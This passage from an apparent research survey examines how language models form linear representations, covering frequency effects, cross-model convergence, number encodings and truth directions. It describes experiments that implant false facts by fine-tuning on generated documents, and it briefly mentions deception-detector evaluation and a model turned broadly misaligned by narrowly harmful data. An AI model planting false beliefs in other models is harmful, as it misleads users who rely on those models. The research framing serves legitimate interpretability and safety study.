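A correlation across 25 relations leaves other explanations open, because relations such as country to capital and star to constellation differ in more than frequency. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, looked for a better predictor in the newer OLMo 3 7B. Their tool, the entity lens, estimates which words the model is likely to produce after a neutral phrase such as "Canada is known for". They checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to a question about, for example, the capital, without specifying the relation to the lens.

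This ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations, compared with 0.46 for co-occurrence. The 0.46 can't be compared directly with the 0.82 of Merullo and colleagues, because it is a rank correlation, uses counts of whole documents, and concerns faithfulness rather than causality. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linear when its answers are already prominent among the model's associations with the subject. This may be compatible with an effect of frequency, since a model can only learn what a country is known for from text that mentions it. In a smaller test on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, the model itself named every capital correctly. The formula named the capital for 7 of the 9 countries from the standard dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 others, which appear less often in text. It answered "Paris" for Morocco and Ivory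 Coast.

Their study also shows how tokens can distort such measurements. Two relations about the years US presidents were born or elected at first seemed perfectly linear, with a faithfulness of 100%. In OLMo 3's tokenizer, the space before a number is a separate token, so the formula matched the model only in predicting a space. When Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, faithfulness fell to 74% and 79%. Leaving the error in would have reduced their main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

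The training procedure also favours linear structure. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) describe text as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a word refers to a woman and whether it refers to royalty. If the odds of one concept don't depend on the others, a model that has learned these odds must represent that concept with parallel differences, at least in part of its vector space. For example, the difference between "king" and "queen" would be parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman". This condition is too strict for real text, but they also proved that, in a simplified version of training, gradient descent pushes the differences towards the same direction anyway. In simulations, linear directions appeared even when the concepts had randomly chosen statistics. Frequency may therefore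 determine how far this linear structure develops, rather than create the tendency towards it.

Testing whether frequency is a cause requires changing the training data. Barez and colleagues say researchers seldom do this at realistic scale because of the cost. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost by repeating only a short part of OLMo 2's training. They identified facts that the model first answered correctly at a certain point in training, then retrained the previous saved version on altered text.

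Replacing the documents in which a fact's subject and object appeared together made the model learn fewer of those facts, but its accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. The model failed to learn the facts at all only when every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, up to 44% of the text, was replaced. Moving relevant documents earlier in training made the model learn more facts earlier. Neither replacing nor moving documents changed accuracy on other facts much.

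Co-occurrence therefore causes some of the learning, but a model can also learn a fact from text that never mentions the fact's two halves together, or from data it trained on before the altered part. This clearly parallels the case of the months, although the experiment measured correct answers and not whether the facts had a linear form. *LMEnt* (2025) found similar exceptions to the effect of frequency without altering the data. Between one saved version and the next, its model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared at most ten times and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times.

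Most of this evidence concerns facts with a definite answer. Merullo and colleagues left out other relations because they are hard to count. For example, models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". Nadkarni and colleagues tested this kind of association by swapping "he" and "she" to go against the stereotype in documents that mentioned a gender-stereotyped profession. After retraining, the model was less biased when it had to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to. Patterns of wording in the training text can therefore shape social associations as well as facts.

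Politeness is harder to study this way because it depends on the wording of a whole request, so there is no subject and object to count. No one has established a frequency threshold for it either. Truth does not fit this approach, because a model could have a perfectly linear map from cities to countries and still have no direction that separates true statements from false ones. That direction would have to come from some regularity among whole statements, such as a tendency for true ones to appear together.

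## Whether differently built models arrive at the same concepts

The main alternative to the view that concepts depend on tokens and training text is that they reflect the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks converge on one statistical model of reality as they improve, whether they learn from text, images or other data. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. On this view, texts and images are like the shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the reality behind them.

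### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues expect models to converge because a single model now has to handle many tasks, and few representations work for all of them. A larger model is also more likely to find the best of these representations. Training favours simple solutions too, so even a very large model is unlikely to end up with a needlessly complicated one.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves that some vision and language models would converge in an idealised world where every event leaves its own distinct record in both text and images. Any two events then occur together equally often in both, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance, is also the same. Some models learn by distinguishing pairs that occur together from random pairs, and the dot products of their vectors approach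 the PMI, up to a constant. A vision model and a language model trained this way would end up with the same dot products between events.

Results for colour fit this prediction. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in small photographs, and compared this arrangement with language models' representations of colour words. Both roughly matched how people perceive colours.

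The proof assumes that no record loses any information about the event. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this assumption makes the PMI identical in text and images. But real records lose information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. They suggest that models can agree only as far as their data contain the same information, and they found more agreement when captions were more detailed.

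Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise more practical doubts. PMI may differ between datasets, a few thousand dimensions may be too few to store it for billions of items, and it is unclear how far the proof applies to models that predict the next token.

### Measuring agreement between two models

Researchers can't compare two models' activations entry by entry, because the entries have no shared meaning and may differ in number. Instead, they give both models the same items and compare how each model arranges them. Suppose two models represent each of six words with a single number:

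| | cat | dog | apple | pear | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −6 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Model B | −6 | −4 | 4 | 6 | −1 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an item's *k* closest items that the two models have in common, averaged over all items. With *k* = 1, both models pair "cat" with "dog", "apple" with "pear" and "car" with "bus", so the overlap is 1. But the larger arrangement differs, with the fruit in the middle in model A and the vehicles in the middle in model B.

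Centered kernel alignment (CKA) detects this difference. It first shifts each model's vectors so that they average to zero, as they already do here. It then takes the dot product of every pair of items within each model. For "cat" and "dog", this is (−6) × (−4) = 24 in both models. For "cat" and "car", it is −24 in model A but 6 in model B. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two complete tables of dot products, K and L:

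CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / (√Σ K(i, j)² × √Σ L(i, j)²) = 3,136 / (106 × 106) ≈ 0.28

Two models can therefore agree perfectly about neighbours and poorly about everything else.

In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance, and they leave open whether this counts as strong agreement. They found only a very weak trend with CKA, a measure that takes into account the similarities between all pairs of items. They preferred neighbour overlap because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

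Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that agreement between language and vision models is better evidence of a shared world than agreement between models trained on the same data, which may have learned the same quirks. Alexei Efros, a critic who advised three of the four researchers behind the hypothesis, notes in the article that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, unlike most of what people see and read.

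### The dispute over what converges

Raw CKA can be high even for unrelated representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that activations with many dimensions look somewhat similar by chance when there are few items to compare. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck. Better models are usually wider and deeper, so both effects can make models seem to converge as they improve.

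To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recalculated the highest score each time. The level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between those items or on the overall arrangement. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

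Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration itself can remove the global trend. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level for every layer, but CKA's chance level rises with the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses. With CKA, the layer with the highest chance level therefore sets the threshold, even if a different layer produced the score. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 and a large model scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35, the raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.38 to 0.31.

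In four families of language models, Shi and colleagues measured how consistently CKA with vision models rises with the language model's size. A value of 1 means that it always rises, and −1 means that it always falls.

| Family | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

When they compared layers at a fixed depth, either halfway through the models or at the end, instead of the best-matching layers, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. So Gröger and colleagues' results don't refute global convergence, but the reply doesn't establish it either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on only three model sizes.

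Both measures also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the trend in neighbour overlap for BLOOMZ's middle layers changed from 0.84 to −0.92, and the trend in CKA also turned from positive to negative. This weakens the case for local convergence too.

In a small set of items, two models may also agree on an item's neighbours only because nothing closer is available. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set from 1,024 captioned images to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photo of a car in the larger set, the vision model may find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. The overlap stayed stable when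 they let the number of neighbours grow in proportion to the set. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but not on the details within them.

The overlap shrinks more slowly when the models have more in common. In tests by Shi and colleagues on 256 to 16,384 images, making the set ten times larger reduced the overlap by about 73% for a vision model and a language model, and by about 38% for two vision models. For copies of one small language model trained from different random seeds, the reduction was only about 2%. These copies share a design, training text and tokenizer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. But it fits the idea that models agree on broad categories because they learn about the same world, and that they need more in common to agree on finer ones.

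*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. It connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, and finds that better models share more of these links, even after calibration. In tests by Shi and colleagues, however, about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to neighbour overlap.

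### Untrained models and rare words

Agreement between language models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 questions about science, maths, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average similarity (CKA) was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights. Neighbour overlap, which is much less sensitive to model width, was also lower between trained models (0.435) than between untrained ones (0.592).

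Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and become less alike with training. Untrained networks of similar design probably group questions by superficial features, such as length or shared words. Training could replace this grouping with one based on meaning, so that models agree less overall but their agreement reflects what the questions mean. Trained models could therefore still have concepts in common, but the result shows that a high similarity score between two language models is poor evidence that they represent the world in the same way unless untrained models score lower.

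Agreement between models is also a poor sign of accuracy. The trained models were more alike on questions most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for maths questions.

Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common English words than on rare ones. This held even for words that are a single token in every model, so the splitting of rare words can't fully explain the difference. They attribute it to sampling noise, since models have fewer examples of rare words to learn from. If this explanation is right, the models are estimating the same structure, and their errors shrink with more examples. That structure could still be a property of English text rather than of the world.

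### A case where the causes are known: numbers

Studying how models represent numbers can show why they converge. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary. They used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each interval. A peak at 10, for example, means the embeddings of 3, 13 and 23 tend to have something in common.

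Every model examined, from recent language models to the old GloVe word vectors, had peaks at 2, 5 and 10. So did a list of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no model.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could use the pattern to find a number's remainder, such as its last digit, the remainder after division by 10. They trained several types of network with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Their score is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. Guessing gets 10% of last digits right, so a probe that gets 86.9% right scores (86.9 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 85.4%.

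A transformer, the usual design for language models, scored 96 on telling odd numbers from even ones and 85 on identifying the last digit. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, did no better than guessing on either task, although its peak at 10 was higher than the transformer's.

A peak can be useless to a probe because it reflects only differences between averages. Suppose a model gives each number from 0 to 7 a score, with one point for being odd and a fixed amount for each earlier pair (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). If that amount is 0.1, the even numbers score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the odd ones 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so any cut-off between 0.3 and 1 separates them. If the amount is 1, the even numbers score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the odd ones 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average odd number still scores one point more than the average even number,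 so the peak at 2 is just as high, but the best cut-off sorts only five of the eight numbers correctly. If the numbers ran to 999, it would sort 501 of 1,000 correctly. In the LSTM, variation among numbers with the same last digit hides the pattern from a probe in much the same way.

To find out where the usable pattern comes from, Fu and colleagues trained the transformer on altered versions of the text:

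| Change to the training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number per sequence | 45.0 |
| Sequences cut to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another sequence | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random | Guessing |

The peaks remained after every change. The random replacement kept each number's overall frequency, so frequency alone is enough to produce the peaks. A usable pattern also requires the links between numbers and the words around them, and between numbers in the same text.

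Architecture and training algorithm also affect what a model learns, along with data and tokens. Adding shortcut connections between layers let the LSTM learn a usable pattern, and replacing the transformer's training algorithm lowered its last-digit score from 85.4 to 72.1.

### How the tokenizer decides the outcome in addition

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition. Numbers had up to nine digits and were split into tokens of up to three digits, so the sum 2,700 + 1,800 = 4,500 became 2|700 + 1|800 = 4|500. To write the last token, the model has to add 700 and 800 and keep the remainder after division by 1,000, which is 500. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, embeddings that track remainders after division by these numbers also help with the task. The models reached nearly perfect probe scores for all three remainders with both training algorithms.

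When every number and every sum fit in a single token, nothing had to wrap around at 1,000. Probe scores stayed near chance, and the patterns in the embeddings changed with the training algorithm and the random seed. The token explanation is convincing, but the tasks also differ in that there are only about 500,000 sums of this kind, and the models saw each one roughly a thousand times.

The base in which numbers are written also affects which remainders models learn. In further experiments with six-digit addition, models trained in base 10 learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while models trained in base 15 learned those for 3, 5 and 15. The probes found no usable remainders in models trained in base 16.

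### A shared world or shared text

The models in these experiments were given the same mathematical facts in different bases, and their representations followed the notation. Representations in models trained on text also follow the notation. The transformer trained on web text scored 63.5 for remainders after division by 5 but close to chance for 3, 7 and 9, even though divisibility by 3 is as much a fact about a number as divisibility by 5. Models agree on 2, 5 and 10 because people write numbers in base 10. Fu and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals develop similar eyes under similar pressures.

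*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. The modest reading is that models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. The strong reading is that they recover the structure of reality, but the paper argues that the hypothesis does not yet meet the criteria for this. The evidence from numbers fits the modest reading, because decimal notation is part of what generates the text.

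Colours are better evidence that the similarity comes from a shared world, since photographs contain no words or tokens and still lead to a similar layout. The circle of months is evidence of intermediate strength, because the symmetry in word co-occurrence that produces it reflects both the seasons and how people write about them.

Two language models may have similar concepts of politeness because they were trained on many of the same web pages. It is harder to explain why several language models have similar truth directions, since the cause could be the facts themselves or the way people write about them. Images help to separate these explanations for colours, but they are less useful for truth, because a photograph on its own makes no statement that could be true or false.

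## How training text gives rise to a representation of truth

A language model's training text has no labels marking sentences as true or false, yet Marks and Tegmark found a direction in LLaMA-2 that separates true statements from false ones. Links between subjects and objects, such as France and Paris, can't produce such a direction on their own, so some other regularity in the text must make tracking whether statements are true useful for predicting the next token.

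### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to represent truth because true statements in training text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later call the Earth flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore give "flat" a higher probability.

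Ravfogel and colleagues checked the hypothesis on real text using *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels events mentioned in articles by whether they happened. They kept 71,274 mentions with a definite label, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions in the same article would both be false in 0.0209² = 0.044% of cases. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

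This evidence is weaker than it looks because a "certain-false" event is one that the text says did not happen. Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge from the text alone. "The army did not attack" would therefore count as a false event even if the sentence is true, while a conspiracy theorist's account of a faked moon landing would count as fact. The figures show that denials cluster in certain articles. False claims may cluster too, but the dataset doesn't identify them.

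### What a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each training example has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise both are random, as in "France Cairo Japan Lima". The two kinds of sequence don't differ in style or topic.

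A model that has memorized the correct attributes can use the first pair to predict the end of the sequence. After "France Paris Japan", the next word is almost certainly "Tokyo", but after "France Cairo Japan" it could be anything. The model therefore benefits from representing one bit, T, which records whether the sequence is true.

We can calculate how much it benefits. A model's loss on a token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave that token. Suppose there are N possible attributes, where N is very large. A model that ignores T gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all N.

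| Sequence | How often | Loss on y′, ignoring T | Loss on y′, using T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes correct | ρ | −log₂ ρ | 0 |
| Both attributes random | 1 − ρ | log₂ N − log₂ (1 − ρ) | log₂ N |

The average saving is the difference between the last two columns, weighted by how often each kind of sequence occurs:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, tracking truth saves 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. The saving is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 1 bit. It falls to 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, and to zero if the text contains no errors.

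### How a mismatch becomes a direction

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a simple transformer can compute the truth bit. It has one layer, no feed-forward network, and attention that takes a plain average over the tokens so far. Each token and each position has its own entry in the activation. A final normalization step divides the activation by its length.

During training, each token's contribution through attention takes a particular form. A subject subtracts itself and adds the attribute stored for it. An attribute does the reverse, adding the subject it belongs to and subtracting itself. The sizes of these terms vary, but if we set them all to 1, the contributions are:

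- "France": − France + Paris
- "Paris": + France − Paris
- "Tokyo": + Japan − Tokyo

For the true pair "France Paris", all the terms cancel, so the sum has a squared length of 0. For the false pair "France Tokyo", the sum is − France + Paris + Japan − Tokyo. No terms cancel, so the squared length is 4.

A linear probe can't yet use this difference. The activations for "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" add up to the same total as those for "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". Any linear score therefore gives the two true pairs the same total as the two false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it.

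Normalization makes the difference linear. The activation at the attribute also contains an entry of 1 for the token itself and another for its position. Attention averages over two tokens, which halves the sum and so divides its squared length by four.

| | "France Paris" | "France Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the sum | 0 | 4 |
| After averaging over two tokens | 0 | 1 |
| Squared length of the whole activation | 2 | 3 |
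| Position entry before normalization | 1 | 1 |
| Position entry after normalization | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |

A probe now only has to check whether the position entry is above, say, 0.64. This separates true pairs from false ones because a false pair makes the whole activation longer, so normalization shrinks every entry more, even the position entry, which has nothing to do with truth in itself.

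The same effect improves the prediction of the second attribute. After a true pair, the activation is shorter, so the correct attribute has a larger score after normalization and the model assigns it a higher probability. After "France Tokyo Egypt", the leftover term for "Paris" gets the same score as "Cairo", so the model splits probability between them.

### Facts first, truth later

In a further experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of a one-layer model, including its embeddings and attention, on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. The model memorized the facts within 1,000 batches of training examples. It then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first pair was false. A linear probe suddenly started to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less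 certain of the correct attribute after a false pair. As the theory predicts, the probe worked only on activations taken after normalization.

The order makes sense, because a model can't detect that an attribute is wrong until it has stored the right one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a related pattern in pretrained models. A single truth direction falls further short of a full linear probe in models that can produce fewer of the tested facts.

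Making errors rarer delayed the separation, but it still appeared when only one sequence in a thousand was false. It never appeared when every sequence was true, so in this setting a model needs to see some false sequences to represent truth. The simplified theory had predicted a separation even with no false sequences, because it assumed that the model always attends to the first pair. A model that can adjust its attention learns to ignore that pair when every sequence is true, since the pair then contains nothing useful.

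Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with feed-forward networks on English sentences, again pairing each true sentence with another true one and each false sentence with another false one. These models went through the same two stages. Each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't explain how a direction could cover many topics.

### Signs of the same process in pretrained models

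Ordinary language models also react to falsehoods in the text before them. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The model gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. A model that just continues the pattern in the text could produce the same drop. However, adding the truth direction to the activations tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences, so the direction does affect the prediction.

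They also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The last column of the table shows how well a probe could classify the preceding sentences as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe for truth (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two stages overlap here, with the probe improving while the model is still learning facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this happens because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalization creates it. The toy model shows that co-occurrence alone can produce a truth direction, but larger models probably compute theirs differently.

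Learning to distinguish truth from plausibility may be less steady than the Pythia figures suggest. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo 3 saved during training. They gave the models claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then asked about common misconceptions and about claims that sound wrong but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During training, the models repeatedly switched between answering by what is true and answering by what sounds true, while their scores on standard tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that deeper and shallower ways of solving a task compete for a limited number of weights, and that the most recent training data may decide which one the model uses. They measured answers rather than directions, so it is unknown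 whether the truth direction itself appears and disappears.

### Truth as frequency

In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. The mechanism only compares a statement with what the model has stored, so if the training text usually paired France with Rome, "France Rome" would cancel and "France Paris" would not.

Correct answers might still have an advantage that doesn't depend on frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with maths problems that each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions his program could have generated. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50%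 of the combined probability.

| Errors in the training text | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|
| Different random errors | 59.0% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 48.8% |

These figures are for a model with 86 million weights. Smaller models trained on the same text showed no preference for the correct solutions. Larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, gave them a share of 55% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90%.

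Correct solutions therefore had a modest advantage over errors that the model couldn't predict, and usually none over errors that formed a consistent system. One exception was a consistent rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem, against which the correct solution had a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He had expected models to favour whichever set of answers was simplest to describe, but the two experiments he designed to confirm this did not.

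This result is worrying because real misinformation is often systematic, although it comes from small models and artificial problems. It also concerns only what the models would write, so it doesn't show whether a probe would classify a consistent falsehood as true.

### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by training models on documents containing false claims. For each claim, they described in detail a world in which it was true, then had a language model write documents set in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. One set of documents consistently gave 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

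To test whether the model now represented the implanted fact as true, they trained a probe on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to that fact. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted false claim as true and the correct claim as false. The success rate was high for most kinds of facts.

In a second, stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model. They then trained probes to find any direction that separates all the false statements, including the implanted ones, from true statements, and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training data.

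| Kind of false fact | Example | Standard probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly fooled | Fooled by all |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly fooled | Fooled by three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly fooled | Detects them |
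| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often detects them | Detects them |

The models' behaviour followed a similar pattern. The model trained on the cake documents used 450°F when it wrote software for an oven, and models maintained most implanted facts through several rounds of argument with another model. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

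So a fairly small set of documents can change what a model represents as true, as long as little else the model has learned contradicts them. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's representation of gravity is hard to change because the correct law appears so often in the original training text or because it fits with so many other facts. This is because the best-known facts usually also fit with the most other facts.

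A probe score doesn't show how firmly a model has adopted a claim. Telling the model in a prompt that the false fact was true also led the standard probe to classify it as true, yet the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, likewise show that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes, rather than just what it says.

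The stricter probe may partly detect how the documents were written. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and that their probe responded to how normal a text seemed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a single topic, such as cake baking, can also leave signs of that topic in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data, as Slocum and colleagues did, removed most of these signs.

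### The persona explanation

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives an older explanation, based on the sources of the text. It proposes that sources that are truthful about one subject are often truthful about others, and share features such as a formal style. A model can group such sources into a truthful "persona", infer from the context whether the current text belongs to it, and continue the text accordingly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out why this helps with prediction: a speaker's values stay consistent from one document to the next.

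The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is closely related, since reliable sources are one reason true statements would appear together, but it doesn't require clues from style. Marks and Tegmark's statements suggest that models can do without such clues. "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" sound equally formal, so a model can tell which is true only by using what it has learned about the cities.

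Joshi and colleagues tested their explanation on Alpaca, an early chat model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. A probe of Alpaca's activations on the question alone could predict better than chance whether its answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to other questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Because the training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, they conclude that the model had switched persona.

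Part of the improvement may simply come from learning to disagree, since many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, an increase within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%, so at least the habit of answering falsely carried over to the new questions.

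An experiment with artificial arithmetic gives better evidence that the structure of the training text matters. Joshi and colleagues invented several speakers who write equations, and gave each operator a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the training text, two speakers were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In the other, each speaker was right about a different set of operators. They then trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether a model trained on the text would answer truthfully. The probe worked better on the remaining operators, and varied much less from run to run, when the text had consistently truthful speakers. The model's concept of truth extended to new cases only when the same speakers were right about many things. However, each equation began with a token naming its speaker, whereas a model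 has to infer the source of most real text.

In a similar experiment, the model represented both the true and the false answer regardless of who was speaking. Probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, far more often than unrelated answers. The speaker therefore seems to have affected which of the two answers the model gave.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that something similar happens when a much larger model plays a role. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and probed false statements that each character would have believed, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

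| Training | Rise in the truth score of false statements |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 |
| Training on narrowly harmful data | 0.28 |

The first two figures are for the characters' false beliefs. The third is for falsehoods about historical evil, in a model that had started to behave badly in general after training on one kind of harmful data. Fine-tuning on a character's answers made the model identify as that character 98% of the time but hardly changed what it represented as true.

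The truth direction therefore reflects more than what the current character thinks. This doesn't refute the persona explanation, because Joshi and colleagues use "persona" for a type of source, and a model can speak as Darwin while representing the conversation as one from a reliable source. But the explanation would need to distinguish the character a model speaks as from the type of source it represents. It would also need to account for differences within a single model, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) finds that truth directions vary with the layer, the task and the instructions in the prompt.

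## How far a truth direction holds across wording, tasks and layers

If a language model has a general concept of truth, one direction should separate true statements from false ones whatever their topic or wording. Marks and Tegmark found evidence of such a direction in LLaMA-2. The direction along which the model's representations of statements about cities varied most also separated true from false statements on other subjects. The directions for different kinds of statement were more alike in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent truth more abstractly.

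Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negated statements, accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to a survey of earlier results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

### Truth and negation

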